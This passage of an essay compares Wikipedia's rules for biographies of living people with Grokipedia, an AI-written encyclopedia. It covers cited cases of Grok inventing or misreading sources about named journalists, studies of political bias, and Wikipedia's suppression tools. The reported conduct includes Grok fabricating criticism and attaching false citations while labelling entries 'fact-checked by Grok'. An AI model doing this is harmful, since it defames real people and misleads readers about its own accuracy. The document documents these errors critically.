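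Grokipedia has its own form of circular reporting. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 citations to conversations between Grok and users of X, Musk's social network. One appears near the start of the entry on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister. The user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him, and Grok ended its answer by describing some of the material as speculative. The sentence that cites the conversation is fairly mild, and such citations are a tiny share of the more than 40 million on the site. Still, a Grok conversation can become a source for Grokipedia without anyone checking it, whereas an error in Wikipedia has to be repeated by a publication, whose staff might catch it, before it can come back as a source.

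### Savage's entry and Adair's

In January 2026 Charlie Savage, a New York Times reporter who covers national security law, compared his Grokipedia entry with its sources. The basic biography was accurate and more detailed than Wikipedia's. The errors that Savage, in *Grokipedia’s Politicized Hallucinations*, lists were in passages about his politics and his critics:

- The entry described an article by Savage dated 30 July 2020 and a reply in National Review dated 3 August, both about Kevin Clinesmith, a former FBI lawyer. Neither article exists. The footnote led to a real piece in which the National Review writer Andrew McCarthy answered Savage's criticism and conceded the main point.
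- It claimed that the Washington Examiner had demanded retractions from Savage in 2022. In reality, Savage had asked the Examiner to retract statements about him, and it corrected one of them.
- It cited a blog post by Charlie Dunlap, a law professor, as evidence that one of Savage's books was biased towards the Obama administration. Dunlap had complained that the book paid too little attention to military lawyers, and had written that he did not think this omission reflected a bias against them.
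- It accused Savage of scrutinising Republican administrations more than Democratic ones, with no source.
- It claimed that critics had accused him of treating a special counsel, John Durham, too harshly. One of the two sources was Durham's report, which doesn't mention Savage, and the other was a CNN column that cited him favourably.

Savage is not a neutral judge of his own entry, but he names the documents, so others can check most of his account. His explanation is weaker evidence because outsiders cannot confirm it. He believes that Grok invents criticism because its makers require it to include conservative views.

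Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact and teaches journalism at Duke University, found two Grokipedia entries about himself. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) counted 32 errors in the one titled "Bill Adair (journalist)", which is about 5,600 words long, or roughly one error every 175 words. He judged that Grok had invented only seven of them, including an award from Manhattan College. He found no errors in Wikipedia's article about him, which has about 700 words.

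The other entry combined his life with that of Marion Danne "Bill" Adair, a baseball player and manager who died in 2002. According to it, one man spent 19 years in minor league baseball, briefly managed the Chicago White Sox in 1970, and then founded PolitiFact and won a Pulitzer Prize. The journalist gave up counting the errors. Both entries were labeled "fact-checked by Grok".

### Which errors the rule would have caught

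The rule works best on invented claims that have no source. Without opening any documents, an editor could remove the charge that Savage scrutinised Republicans more closely, because it is plainly contentious and cites nothing. An invented award is more likely to survive because few readers would think to challenge it, so it may not count as contentious until Adair himself objects. Wikipedia's ordinary verifiability policy would still allow an editor to remove it, but with less urgency.

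When an invented claim has a footnote, someone must read the source to catch it. The same is true when Grok misreads a real source, as it did with Dunlap's post and the CNN column. The living-persons policy clearly forbids these claims because it covers original interpretations of sources, but an editor who checks only whether the publication is respectable will miss them. Dunlap's post might fail even that check, because it is a blog.

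Some misreadings are easier to detect. PolitiFact reported that Grokipedia's entry on the Canadian singer Feist says her father died in May 2021 and cites a 2017 Vice article. A program that compared the two dates would have flagged the error. The Clinesmith passage had a similar flaw, since he pleaded guilty on 19 August 2020, nearly three weeks after the date of Savage's supposed article.

The merged biography is the hardest case for a rule about sources, because every baseball statistic in it could come from an excellent reference book and still be false of the journalist. Readers will notice that something is wrong when a Pulitzer winner has managed the White Sox, but a merger of two accountants with the same name would look ordinary. If a newspaper had reported a fraud investigation into a different Anna Reeve, the claim that the charity director was investigated would pass every test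 of source quality. Editors have to establish whom a source is about before they judge its quality. An automatic filter for living people could also fail, because it might look up the baseball player, find that he died in 2002 and exempt the whole article.

Mike Caulfield, who writes about using AI to check facts, argues that most AI errors are not inventions and that models much more often merge two different things into one. Adair's count is consistent with the first claim, since 25 of the 32 errors were not inventions, but one entry is weak evidence about the millions of others.

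A machine-written encyclopedia could apply much of the rule automatically. It could refuse to use blocklisted sources, and a second model could compare each claim with the page it cites, much as Saeed and Razniewski's checker compared LLMpedia's claims with outside evidence. The check would have to come before publication to protect people as Wikipedia's rule does. On Grokipedia, a claim stays up while somebody argues against it. *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (Savage, 2026) recounts that Grok eventually deleted one of the falsehoods about Savage after weighing his evidence that the events had never happened. On Wikipedia, whoever wanted to keep the claim would have had to produce the evidence. Immediate removal also requires somebody to be running the site, and according to Lawfare, Grokipedia's articles seem to have stopped changing too during its halt in 2026.

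### Leaving a gap

Removing a claim often leaves nothing in its place. In May 2006, Wales titled two messages "Zero information is preferred to misleading or false information". A writer who follows this principle must stop when the sources run out, even if the article looks unfinished.

Language models vary greatly in how often they do this. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of the factual questions a model fails to answer correctly on which it guesses wrongly instead of declining to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) put the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

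These rates cover only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so they are not overall error rates. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, while another answers only 40 correctly and guesses wrongly on 11% of the rest. The first makes about six errors and the second about seven, even though the first is more prone to guessing. But if the questions concern people so obscure that both models know only 40 answers, the first makes about 35 errors and the second still about seven. A tendency to guess therefore matters most in biographies of little-known people.

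The figures are only a rough guide to Grokipedia, because they do not include Grok and because Grok can look at web pages when it drafts an entry. Access to sources did not prevent the errors about Savage, however. Several were in a section headed "Controversies and Criticism", and he thinks Grok invented material when it could not find enough to fill it. If he is right, the instruction to write such a section may have mattered as much as the model's general tendency to guess. A program could drop the heading if it found no reliable criticism to put under it.

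The low rates for the Gemini models suggest that language models don't have to guess, and that their makers have considerable control over whether they do. But restraint can also leave out useful material. Adair complained that his Wikipedia article, though accurate, dwelt on trivial events, gave too little emphasis to larger ones and contained no criticism of his work, whereas Grok had found useful details in obscure parts of the web. Prospect published a similar comparison by a writer whose Grokipedia entry was almost five times as long as his Wikipedia one. Most of what is online about him comes from his own blog, which Wikipedia's editors can use only for limited claims. An encyclopedia that applied their rule to every biography would lose some accurate details along with the false ones.

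## What to leave out, and how much weight to give the rest

A fact about a living person can come from an excellent source and still not belong on Wikipedia. Editors have three rules for deciding what to leave out. They are easy to confuse because each makes biographies shorter. The presumption in favour of privacy applies to particular facts, such as somebody's date of birth. The one-event rule determines whether a person should have a biography at all. Due weight determines how much space a biography gives to the facts and opinions it includes.

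### Privacy, single events and due weight

For personal information, Wikipedia's biographies of living persons policy sets a standard "higher than mere existence of a reliable source". Editors give a full date of birth only if reliable sources have published it widely, or if sources connected with the person have published it in a way that suggests the person doesn't mind. They may name a relative if the name is well sourced and helps readers understand the subject, but the presumption of privacy is strong for family members who are not public figures. They don't put anyone in a category for a religion or a sexual orientation unless the person has publicly identified with it and it is relevant to their public life. So an accurate newspaper report that a minister is gay is not enough to list him among gay politicians.

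As with painful facts, the people least in public life get the most protection. When the subject is relatively unknown, editors include only what is relevant to her notability. Anna Reeve, an invented example, is notable for directing a small charity. An article can describe how the charity grew under her, but it should leave out her treatment for depression, even if two good newspapers have reported it.

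Under the one-event rule, editors should generally avoid a separate biography of a living person when all three of these conditions hold:

1. Reliable sources cover the person only in the context of a single event.
2. The person otherwise has a low profile and is likely to keep it.
3. The event is not significant, or the person's role in it was not substantial or not well documented.

Editors then usually move the information to the article on the event and redirect the person's name there. If Reeve had been in the news only once, for pulling a child out of a river, she would meet all three conditions. If she later won a seat in Parliament, she would no longer meet the second and could have a biography. John Hinckley Jr., who shot President Ronald Reagan in 1981, has a biography although he is known for a single event, because the assassination attempt was significant and his role in it was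 substantial and well documented.

Editors decide separately whether the article on the event should name the people involved. If few sources have published a private person's name, or a court has concealed it, they often prefer to leave it out if readers lose little context. A scholarly article that gives the name is a stronger reason to include it than a brief mention in the news.

Due weight is the neutrality policy's rule on proportion. In a biography, no opinion should get disproportionate space, headings should be broadly neutral, and recent events should not crowd out the rest of a life. Suppose a good newspaper reports that former employees accuse Reeve of bullying. Privacy is a weak reason for leaving this out, because the accusation concerns the work she is known for. But if a dozen other reports describe the charity's success, the accusation merits a sentence or two. A section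 headed "Bullying scandal" that filled half the page would break the rule even if every sentence in it were true.

The rule on accusations of crime, which the fraud claim about Reeve illustrated, protects people who are not public figures. It applies to every article, including the one about the crime, and neither an arrest nor an investigation counts as a conviction. Editors must consider leaving the accusation out but don't have to do so, which means two editors can both follow the rule and disagree about the result. The policy is stricter about labels, and editors may add somebody to a category such as "Criminals" only after a conviction that no court has overturned.

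### The kidnapping of David Rohde

The Taliban kidnapped David Rohde, a reporter for The New York Times, in Afghanistan in November 2008. His editors believed publicity would make him more valuable to his captors and less likely to survive, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Was Wikipedia correct to censor news of David Rohde's capture?* (2009). They persuaded about 40 news organisations not to report the kidnapping.

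Keeping the news off Wikipedia was harder. Reason's *Who Watches the Wikipedians?* quotes the newspaper's own report that an unregistered user added the kidnapping to Rohde's article the day after it happened, citing an Afghan news agency. Michael Moss, another Times reporter, deleted the addition, and the same user restored it with a note of protest. Moss, a friend of Rohde's, also edited the article to emphasise Rohde's reporting, according to ABA Journal's *How N.Y. Times Pretty Much Kept Reporter's Kidnapping Off Wikipedia*. The Times then asked Wales for help. He enlisted administrators, who kept removing the news while other editors tried to add it, until Rohde escaped in June 2009.

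Wales's motive for the removals was the danger to Rohde, but he defended them by citing Wikipedia's sourcing rules. Only one news report and a couple of blogs had mentioned the kidnapping, so volunteers could reasonably treat it as unconfirmed. He conceded that he would have had "a really hard time with it" if a reliable source had covered the story. Bob Garfield, who interviewed him for On the Media's *The Silent Treatment*, objected that the Times's request had confirmed the report. Wales agreed that he had known it was true, but said he had no obligation to report everything he knew.

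Some journalists approved. Murad Ahmed of Times Online thought that privacy occasionally matters more than freedom of speech, and that keeping Rohde alive was such a case. Adam Reilly of the Boston Phoenix pointed out that anyone who wanted to publicise the kidnapping could have contacted another outlet or started a blog. But Kit Eaton of Fast Company asked what other news Wikipedia was hiding. Nieman Lab's *Was the NYT wrong to conceal David Rohde's kidnapping?* (2009) accused the press of a double standard, because journalists routinely report the kidnapping of non-journalists. It added that there was no evidence that silence had saved Rohde's life, and some evidence that the kidnappers only wanted money.

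Rohde's survival doesn't settle the argument, because nobody knows what his captors would have done if the story had run. Wales said that if they had killed him, people would have asked whether publicity might have saved him.

None of the three rules on selection clearly covers this case. A reporter's capture by the Taliban is not a private matter like an illness, Rohde was not known only for one event, and the kidnapping would have belonged in any account of his life. Editors could rely only on the general instruction to consider possible harm, which doesn't set how severe or how likely the harm must be. Reagle's *Wikipedia Suppressing News* reports that the editor Apoc2400 later proposed a more exact rule, under which Wikipedia would hold back information in the short term if it was not widely and reliably sourced, was of little public interest and was likely to have "very severe direct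 negative consequences". Wales told On the Media that Wikipedia had no fixed policy for such cases because each would be different.

A language model would have had particular trouble with Rohde's article. In late 2008, the public web contained a report of the kidnapping but no explanation of why 40 news organisations were not covering it, because publishing the explanation would have defeated the purpose of their silence. A model with a strict sourcing rule might have happened to leave the report out. Leaving it out because of the danger would have required someone at the company to take a phone call and intervene.

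### Chelsea Manning's name

On 22 August 2013 Chelsea Manning, the American soldier who had leaked classified documents to WikiLeaks, announced that she was a woman. BuzzFeed News quoted her request that people use her new name and the feminine pronoun "starting today". Her Wikipedia article was then called "Bradley Manning". Abigail Brady, an administrator who edits as Morwen, suggested a new title on the talk page, waited until a few editors agreed and renamed the article. Another editor reversed the change almost at once. Brady told Hern (2013), in *Behind the Wikipedia wars*, that she asked that editor whether they had read the source she had cited. They had not, and apologised, so she changed the title again.

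Her opponents made two arguments. An editor quoted in Wikipedia's *Talk:Chelsea Manning/Archive 5* (2013) objected that the change was plainly controversial and so needed a formal discussion first. Eruditorum Press' *Wikipedia Goes All-In on Transphobia*, which disagrees with her opponents, recounts their other argument, that an article's title should be its subject's most common name. Most press coverage of Manning had called her Bradley.

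Brady's supporters replied that Wikipedia's style guide already told editors to use a person's preferred name and pronouns for the whole of their life. They also raised the issue of harm. Sue Gardner, who was executive director of the Wikimedia Foundation but wrote as a volunteer editor, argued in *How Wikipedia got it wrong on Chelsea Manning and why* (2013) that editors had a responsibility to respect Manning's dignity and not to prolong her victimisation. She rejected the view that the dispute set accuracy against kindness. She thought editors who knew little about transgender people had set the tone, whereas Wikipedians had deferred to the astronomers who decided that Pluto was not a planet. A reader commented on her post that editors had argued about Pluto for weeks too.

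Several hundred editors took part in the discussion, according to *Manning "put back in the closet"; State involvement in the Azerbaijani Wikipedia* (Kolbe, 2013). On 31 August three administrators restored the old title because they found "a clear absence of consensus for the page to be moved", and they set a 30-day hold. The article continued to call her Chelsea and "she". *Chelsea Manning gets put back in the closet by Wikipedia* (Hern, 2013) explains that the administrators needed only a lack of agreement on the new title to undo the change, whereas choosing "Bradley" afresh would have needed agreement that it was the better title.

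The Arbitration Committee's 2007 ruling could not resolve this disagreement in the usual way. Editors can leave out a disputed paragraph until they agree to include it, but an article has to have a title. When editors disagreed about the title, the default was the older one, which the article's subject had asked people to stop using.

In October editors agreed to rename the article "Chelsea Manning" because, according to Wikipedia's *Talk:Chelsea Manning*, most sources had by then adopted the name. Editors therefore did not have to decide whether harm to Manning should have outweighed common usage in August. The Arbitration Committee had also accepted the case, but Neotarf (2014), in *Examining the Committee's year*, reports that the Committee was mainly concerned with discriminatory speech and the scope of the living-persons policy, since it has no authority over content.

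Wikipedia's style guide now also has a rule that works like the presumption in favour of privacy. The rule, as quoted by Pirate Wires, a publication critical of Wikipedia, requires editors to leave a living transgender person's former name out of every page unless the person was notable under that name. This applies even when a good source gives the name. Editors can still mention Manning's former name because she was famous before she changed it.

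### The suspect in the killing of Iryna Zarutska

On 22 August 2025 a man stabbed Iryna Zarutska, a 23-year-old Ukrainian refugee, to death on a train in Charlotte, North Carolina. Surveillance cameras filmed the attack, and police arrested a suspect as he left the train. Some editors removed the suspect's name from Wikipedia's article about the killing, and others tried to have the article deleted, according to *Wikipedia editors attempted to delete Charlotte murder article* (Spector, 2025), a Fox News report that relied on The Free Press.

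The policy supported the editors who removed the name, because the suspect was not a public figure and no court had convicted him. Police sometimes arrest the wrong person, and an encyclopedia article that links a name to a murder may stay in search results long after the charge has failed.

Critics answered that police had already identified the man and the press was reporting his long criminal record, so the omission did little to protect him. They also saw political bias, and some accused Wikipedia of silencing victims who didn't fit a preferred narrative, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Faces Backlash Over Attempt to Delete Page on Ukrainian Refugee's Killing*. The Blaze's *Wikipedia editors are trying to scrub the record clean*, a hostile account from a conservative outlet, quotes one editor's remark that it was "standard here not to name suspected perpetrators". Another replied,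 "Unless his name is Kyle Rittenhouse", the teenager who shot three men during unrest in Kenosha, Wisconsin, in 2020 and was later acquitted by a jury.

The reply has some merit. The policy describes public figures as having "a multitude of reliable published sources", and wide coverage of a crime can give an unknown suspect the same within days. So editors who name one suspect because the press has made him famous need a reason not to name the next. But the exchange doesn't show that the editors were biased, because one pair of cases could differ for many reasons. A fair test would need to compare how editors treated many suspects.

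The article survived, and a later copy of Wikipedia's *Killing of Iryna Zarutska* names the suspect in its opening paragraph. It also mentions a December 2025 finding that he was incapable of proceeding to trial on the state charges. A conviction would have ended the argument about naming him, but a court cannot convict a man who is unfit to stand trial. Editors were only required to consider leaving his name out, and they included it.

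A machine-written encyclopedia could avoid some of this inconsistency. Its makers could tell the model to withhold the name of every suspect who is not a public figure until a court convicts them, so the result would not depend on which editors were online. The model would still have to decide who counts as a public figure, and a political leaning could influence that decision, as it might an editor's. Researchers have looked for such a leaning in Grokipedia's biographies of politicians.

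### How Grokipedia portrays politicians

In 2019 Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a bill that prohibited abortion once doctors could detect a fetal heartbeat. Wikipedia reports the signing in a neutral tone, while Grokipedia's sentence about it begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate". In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) examined whether this was typical by comparing the two sites' biographies of Democratic and Republican politicians, from Andrew Jackson to members of the current Congress. Their first sample, from February 2026, had 1,162 politicians. In November, five days after the midterm elections, they collected the articles again and added 452 people, for a total of 1,614.

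The researchers split each biography into sentences and used a classifier to estimate how likely each sentence's author was to support conservatives and how likely to support liberals. An article's lean is its average conservative probability minus its average liberal probability. The shift is Grokipedia's lean minus Wikipedia's, so a positive shift means Grokipedia's article reads as more conservative.

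In the February sample, Grokipedia's article was further to the right for 89% of the 572 Republicans and 53% of the 590 Democrats. The average shift was 0.126 for Republicans, equivalent to about one more sentence in eight reading as if a conservative wrote it, and 0.001 for Democrats. In the Democrats' articles, conservative-sounding and liberal-sounding sentences had both become more common by almost the same amount, so the two cancelled out. Koch and Posztos got nearly identical results when they repeated the comparison for the same people in November, after the apparent rewrite of March 2026.

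Party turned out to matter less than ideology. For 1,022 of the politicians, Koch and Posztos had a score based on their votes in Congress, on which negative numbers are liberal and positive numbers conservative. As the score rises by one unit, the lean rises by 0.210 on Wikipedia and by 0.437 on Grokipedia, about twice as steeply. The shift follows a simple formula:

shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology score

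A conservative with a score of 0.5 moves about 0.18 to the right, a liberal at −0.5 moves about 0.05 to the left, and a moderate Democrat at −0.3 hardly moves. This explains why only about half of the Democrats shifted right. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum and suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of their supporters.

They also tested whether Musk's politics explained the pattern. His political action committee, America PAC, had spent at least $100,000 in the 2024 or 2026 races of 27 of the Republicans. Their biographies shifted by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money. The difference of 0.016 is too small to distinguish from chance. With so few politicians, the test could rule out a large bonus for Musk's candidates but not a small one.

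Koch and Posztos name three limitations. The classifier cannot separate taking a politician's side from describing their positions, so a longer account of a conservative's voting record could make its author look conservative. The voting scores exist only for members of Congress, which leaves out 592 of the 1,614 politicians. Without biographies by other language models to compare, they cannot tell whether the stretching is specific to Grok. Many of the subjects are long dead, so the living-persons policy would not apply to them, but Grokipedia's slope was also about twice Wikipedia's among the 488 members of the current Congress.

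### Why other studies give a different picture

Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, compared the two sites' articles on 1,394 people who had served in governments around the world between 2016 and 2023. They asked four language models, Claude, DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok, to rate each article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against its subject to strongly biased in favour. On average, the models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7% of Wikipedia's as biased. All four, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as less neutral.

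Vlahos and colleagues then compared the ratings with experts' scores for each politician's party. Grokipedia tended to favour politicians from economically right-wing parties and to be harsher on those whose parties support equality for gay and transgender people. Wikipedia leaned mildly the other way on gay and transgender equality, and its ratings had no significant link to parties' economic policy. But the judges differed widely in strictness. DeepSeek rated 86.9% of all the articles neutral, while Claude rated only 25% neutral. Nobody has yet checked the ratings against those of human readers.

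The third study, Yasseri and Mohammadi's *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (2025), looked at sources instead of wording. It matched 17,790 of Wikipedia's most-edited articles with their Grokipedia counterparts and scored the political leaning of the news outlets each article cited. Where Grokipedia's text stayed close to Wikipedia's, the citations leaned the same way. Where Grok had rewritten heavily, they moved to the right but remained left of centre on the whole. The version published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2026 found the consistent rightward shift in articles on religion, history, literature and art, according to Trinity College Dublin's summary, *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026).

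| Study | Articles compared | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koch and Posztos | 1,614 US politicians | Whether sentences sound conservative or liberal | Grokipedia exaggerates differences of ideology |
| Vlahos and colleagues | 1,394 members of governments worldwide | Language models' ratings of bias for or against the subject | Grokipedia favours the economic right |
| Yasseri and Mohammadi | 17,790 heavily edited pages on all subjects | Political leaning of the news outlets cited | Similar overall, with a shift to the right in rewritten articles |

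The studies disagree most about left-wing politicians. If Grok writes about everyone as their supporters would, strong liberals should get friendlier biographies on Grokipedia. But Vlahos and colleagues found that articles tended to be less favourable the further left a party's economic policy was. The formula from Koch and Posztos explains part of this disagreement because it is not symmetrical. If a move towards a politician's own side counts as favourable, the conservative at 0.5 gains almost four times as much as the liberal at −0.5, so a study of favouritism would find a tilt to the right.

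The remaining conflict may come from comparing American politicians with members of governments worldwide, or from the classifier's difficulty in separating description from support. A study that had people read the same biographies and judge both ideology and fairness could distinguish these explanations.

The finding that the sites are similar overall is easier to reconcile with the others. Averages over many subjects hide shifts in opposite directions, and Koch and Posztos themselves found a shift of only 0.002 across all 98,013 biographies they could match. Counting citations would also miss the phrase about DeWine's views, because Grok could have added it without changing the source.

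None of this shows which site gives due weight, because all three studies compare Grokipedia with Wikipedia, whereas due weight depends on what reliable sources have published about the person. If Wikipedia's biography of a conservative is too harsh, a move to the right could be a correction. This is possible, since Vlahos and colleagues cite earlier research that found more negative sentiment towards right-of-centre public figures on Wikipedia. But a correction would not normally make biographies of the most liberal politicians more liberal as well, and on that point the evidence from Koch and Posztos counts against Grokipedia.

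### When every detail is already public

Due weight concerns an article's balance, but its length can do damage even when the balance is fair. Among the heavily edited pages that Yasseri and Mohammadi compared, Grokipedia's articles averaged 7,662 words and Wikipedia's 6,280. Most of those pages cover prominent subjects, about which there is plenty to write, and the difference can be far greater for minor figures. Adair's Grokipedia entry, for example, was eight times as long as his Wikipedia article.

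Suppose that over 20 years Anna Reeve's local newspaper has reported her objection to a neighbour's extension, her time and age in a half-marathon, her father's funeral with the names of his children, and the stall she ran at her son's school fair. Each report is accurate, comes from a reliable source and accuses nobody of wrongdoing. A model could combine all four in one biography without breaking any sourcing rule, but a stranger could then learn from it roughly where Reeve lives, how old she is, who her relatives are and where to find her son.

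Wikipedia's editors would leave out all four details because none of them is relevant to her work at the charity. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity gives another reason to omit them. People share information in a particular setting, with expectations about who will use it and for what, so moving it to another setting can wrong them even if it was never secret. Reeve's neighbours could read about the school fair in the local paper, but they could not search for her name online and find a chronological account of her life.

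A second model that checked Grok's drafts one claim at a time would approve each of these details. To protect Reeve, it would have to look at the whole article, work out why she is known, and check whether readers need each detail to understand that. Language models can probably make many of these judgements, but leaving out details conflicts with the purpose of an encyclopedia that competes on how much it contains.

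Outsiders could test whether Grok treats the living with more restraint than the dead. Mehdizadeh and colleagues propose comparing biographies of living and dead people on both sites, though their interest is in citations. The comparison would need to account for how the literature about people changes after they die. If Wikipedia's articles became more personal after their subjects died and Grokipedia's did not, that would suggest that the policy restrains Wikipedia's editors and that nothing similar restrains Grok.

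xAI does have some control over length. Across the 1,394 politicians in the study by Vlahos and colleagues, the average Grokipedia article fell from around 15,500 words in version 0.1 to 6,500 in version 0.2. A shorter biography is not necessarily a more private one, however. If Grok cut Reeve's entry by half, it could drop the history of her charity and keep the name of her son's school.

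## Hiding what has already been published

An editor who thinks a biography should not name a child's school can delete the sentence in seconds. The earlier version stays in the revision history, where anyone can open, copy or link to it. Keeping old versions is useful for most mistakes, but it also leaves a deleted home address or telephone number easy to find.

Wikipedia's editors have four ways to deal with an unwanted passage. Wikipedia's *Oversight/FAQ* sets out most of the differences between the last two.

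| Act | Who can still read the text | Public trace | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverting an edit | Everyone, through the revision history | Both versions and the revert | Any editor |
| Deleting a page | Administrators and a few others with special access | An entry in the deletion log | Any administrator |
| Revision deletion | Administrators and a few others with special access | A struck-out line in the page's history and an entry in the deletion log | Any administrator or oversighter |
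| Suppression | Oversighters, stewards (volunteers with powers across all the Foundation's wikis) and some Foundation staff | A struck-out line in the page's history, but no public log entry | Any oversighter |

Hiding text usually removes more than the offending words from view. Each version in a page's history is a copy of the whole page, so if someone adds Anna Reeve's telephone number and three people correct commas before anybody notices, four versions contain the number. An administrator has to hide the text of all four, including the harmless corrections.

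### The first oversight tool

Until 2006, administrators who wanted to hide bad versions of a page had to delete the whole page and then restore all the other versions. This was often impossible on pages with very long histories without a software developer's help. The Signpost's *New revision-hiding feature added* reports that people were putting administrators' phone numbers and possibly libellous claims into these pages and into the notes attached to edits.

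Brion Vibber, a developer, wrote a tool that removed individual versions, and it was first used on 28 May 2006. Soon afterwards 17 people had access to it: the 14 members of the Arbitration Committee, Wales, Vibber and one other trusted volunteer. By then they had removed 93 versions. The tool kept its own log, an improvement on removals by developers, which had left no record.

But the page's history showed no sign of the removal. Risker, a long-serving oversighter, recalled on Wikipedia's oversight talk page that the old tool made it impossible for anyone to know the information had ever been there. This kept secrets well, but it also falsified the history, because any surviving changes from a removed version looked like the work of the next editor. Mistakes were also hard to repair, because only a developer could restore a version. Vibber himself described the tool as a temporary hack.

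RevisionDelete, which replaced Wikipedia's earlier Oversight tool, hides a version of a page instead of removing it. The version's line stays in the page's history with the text, the editor's name or the attached note struck out, in any combination, and an oversighter can reverse the decision. According to West and Lee (2011), in *What Wikipedia Deletes*, about 40 oversighters got the tool in January 2009 and about 1,800 administrators got it in May 2010. In 2010, administrators and oversighters revised their first decision about what to hide 816 times, and in 69% of those cases they made more of the version visible.

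### What oversighters hide, and how to ask them

Most suppressions protect privacy. West and Lee found that addresses and telephone numbers were the most common reason for suppression in a sample of suppressed edits from August 2010. Oversighters also hide potentially libellous claims, personal details that children post about themselves, and the IP addresses of account holders who forgot to log in, which can reveal roughly where they live.

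An obscene insult normally stays in the page history unless it also makes a damaging claim, for example that the person committed a crime. Oversighters usually hide copyright violations and trade secrets only if the Wikimedia Foundation's lawyers ask. Threats of violence go to the Foundation's emergency staff, although oversighters may hide private information in them.

Anyone can request suppression by email, even without an account. The request should identify the page and the edit and explain the problem. Oversighters cannot hide the current version of a page, so whoever finds the material should first edit it out. They should not mention it on a noticeboard, because a public request to hide a telephone number shows more people where to find it and can provoke someone into copying it elsewhere. The oversighters are volunteers, and Wikipedia's oversight FAQ warns that they cannot always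 act at once.

Sometimes hiding a version doesn't stop the person who wrote it. Risker recounts that an administrator once lifted an oversighter's block on a popular editor, thinking the editor had been punished enough, and the editor promptly posted the same private material again. Oversighters now have their own kind of block, which lasts until the person understands the problem and agrees not to repeat it. Other administrators leave these blocks alone because they cannot see the evidence. The oversight team reviews each one.

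### Checking people whose work is secret

Suppression protects Reeve only if very few people can read what an oversighter has hidden. But this secrecy also prevents readers, and even administrators, from judging whether the oversighter hid a telephone number or an embarrassing fact about a friend. A public explanation can be nearly as harmful as the hidden text. Administrators who hide a version can give "pending suppression" as their reason, but West and Lee found no case in which anyone had done so. They suggest that the label would draw attention to the text that administrators should not read.

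Every Wikipedia reader can see that a version is hidden, but only oversighters can read the text or the log showing who suppressed it. Any of them can question the decision and undo it. The Arbitration Committee appoints oversighters after vetting, and they must accept the Foundation's confidentiality rules. Since 2025 they have also had to use two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, because a stolen password would expose everything they have hidden.

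The committee publishes statistics on each oversighter. Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee's *Arbitration Committee/Audit/Statistics* covers October 2024 to March 2025:

| Month | Suppressions |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 1,087 |
| November 2024 | 905 |
| December 2024 | 664 |
| January 2025 | 695 |
| February 2025 | 598 |
| March 2025 | 567 |

That is 4,516 in six months, or about 750 a month, compared with about 470 a month in 2010. These figures count logged actions, not people protected. One action can hide several versions, and one request can need many actions or none. Of the 48 volunteers who held the role at some point in those months, three made about 45% of the suppressions. One of them made nearly half of October's, so a single person's absence could change a monthly total considerably.

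The numbers measure how much each oversighter hides, but not whether the decisions were right. In April 2009 the Arbitration Committee set up an Audit Subcommittee to investigate complaints, as The Signpost reported. The subcommittee published anonymised summaries, and according to *Arbitration Committee/Audit Subcommittee/Reports*, most complaints ended without action. Outsiders couldn't tell whether oversighters rarely misused their powers or the auditors were too lenient, because they couldn't read the disputed material. The subcommittee is no longer active, and the Arbitration Committee reviews the use of the tools itself.

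Holders of these powers can lose them. In 2023 the committee suspended one of its members, Beeblebrox, for six months because he had disclosed its confidential discussions on outside forums. It also took away his oversight rights for that period, according to The Signpost. It had warned him in 2021.

The other case involved CheckUser, a private tool that shows which internet addresses an account has used. In May 2025 arbitrators noticed that a Foundation employee had run a large number of checks on English Wikipedia. *Court order snips out part of Wikipedia article* (JPxG, Bri and Soni, 2025) reports that the Foundation admitted the checks were excessive and badly logged. The Foundation said it had destroyed the data and would tell the committee about any future use of more than ten checks.

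Volunteers caught the organisation that hosts their site because they could read its log, but they could not tell other editors whom the employee had checked or why. Readers have to trust the committee about suppression in much the same way, though they can at least vote its members out.

### How quickly editors hid things in 2010

Andrew West and Insup Lee, then at the University of Pennsylvania, ran the first study of revision deletion. They collected the public log for 2010, which listed 49,161 hidden versions, and grouped these into 18,907 incidents. Of these incidents, 11,021 involved insults or offensive claims, and 2,146 were copyright violations. Most of the insults and offensive claims they read were aimed at a particular person.

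The public log doesn't include suppressions, so the researchers saved the text of every article edit made in August 2010, about four million in all, and requested the same edits from Wikipedia several months later. If an edit had become unavailable but its removal was not in the public log, an oversighter must have suppressed it. They found more than 100 suppressed edits this way.

For incidents after administrators gained the tool in May 2010, the median time until someone hid the text was two hours. The text was live for a median of only about two minutes, because other editors reverted it first, and it typically got one or two views in that time. Copyright violations were harder to spot and lasted about three weeks.

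These figures are encouraging, but they count only what editors caught. They leave out any damaging claim that nobody had noticed by the end of 2010, as they would have left out Seigenthaler's biography during its first four months. Medians also don't show the worst cases. Over the year, about 5.9 million page views, or 0.007% of the total, included text that editors later hid. The study is also 15 years old, so it can't show how quickly today's editors respond.

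Wikipedia can hide text on its own servers, but this does little about copies elsewhere. Two researchers with ordinary access kept readable copies of text that oversighters later hid. They had legal advice and didn't publish any of it, but anyone else could have collected the same edits. The same problem arose in 2005, when other sites had copied Seigenthaler's false biography.

### Removals ordered by courts

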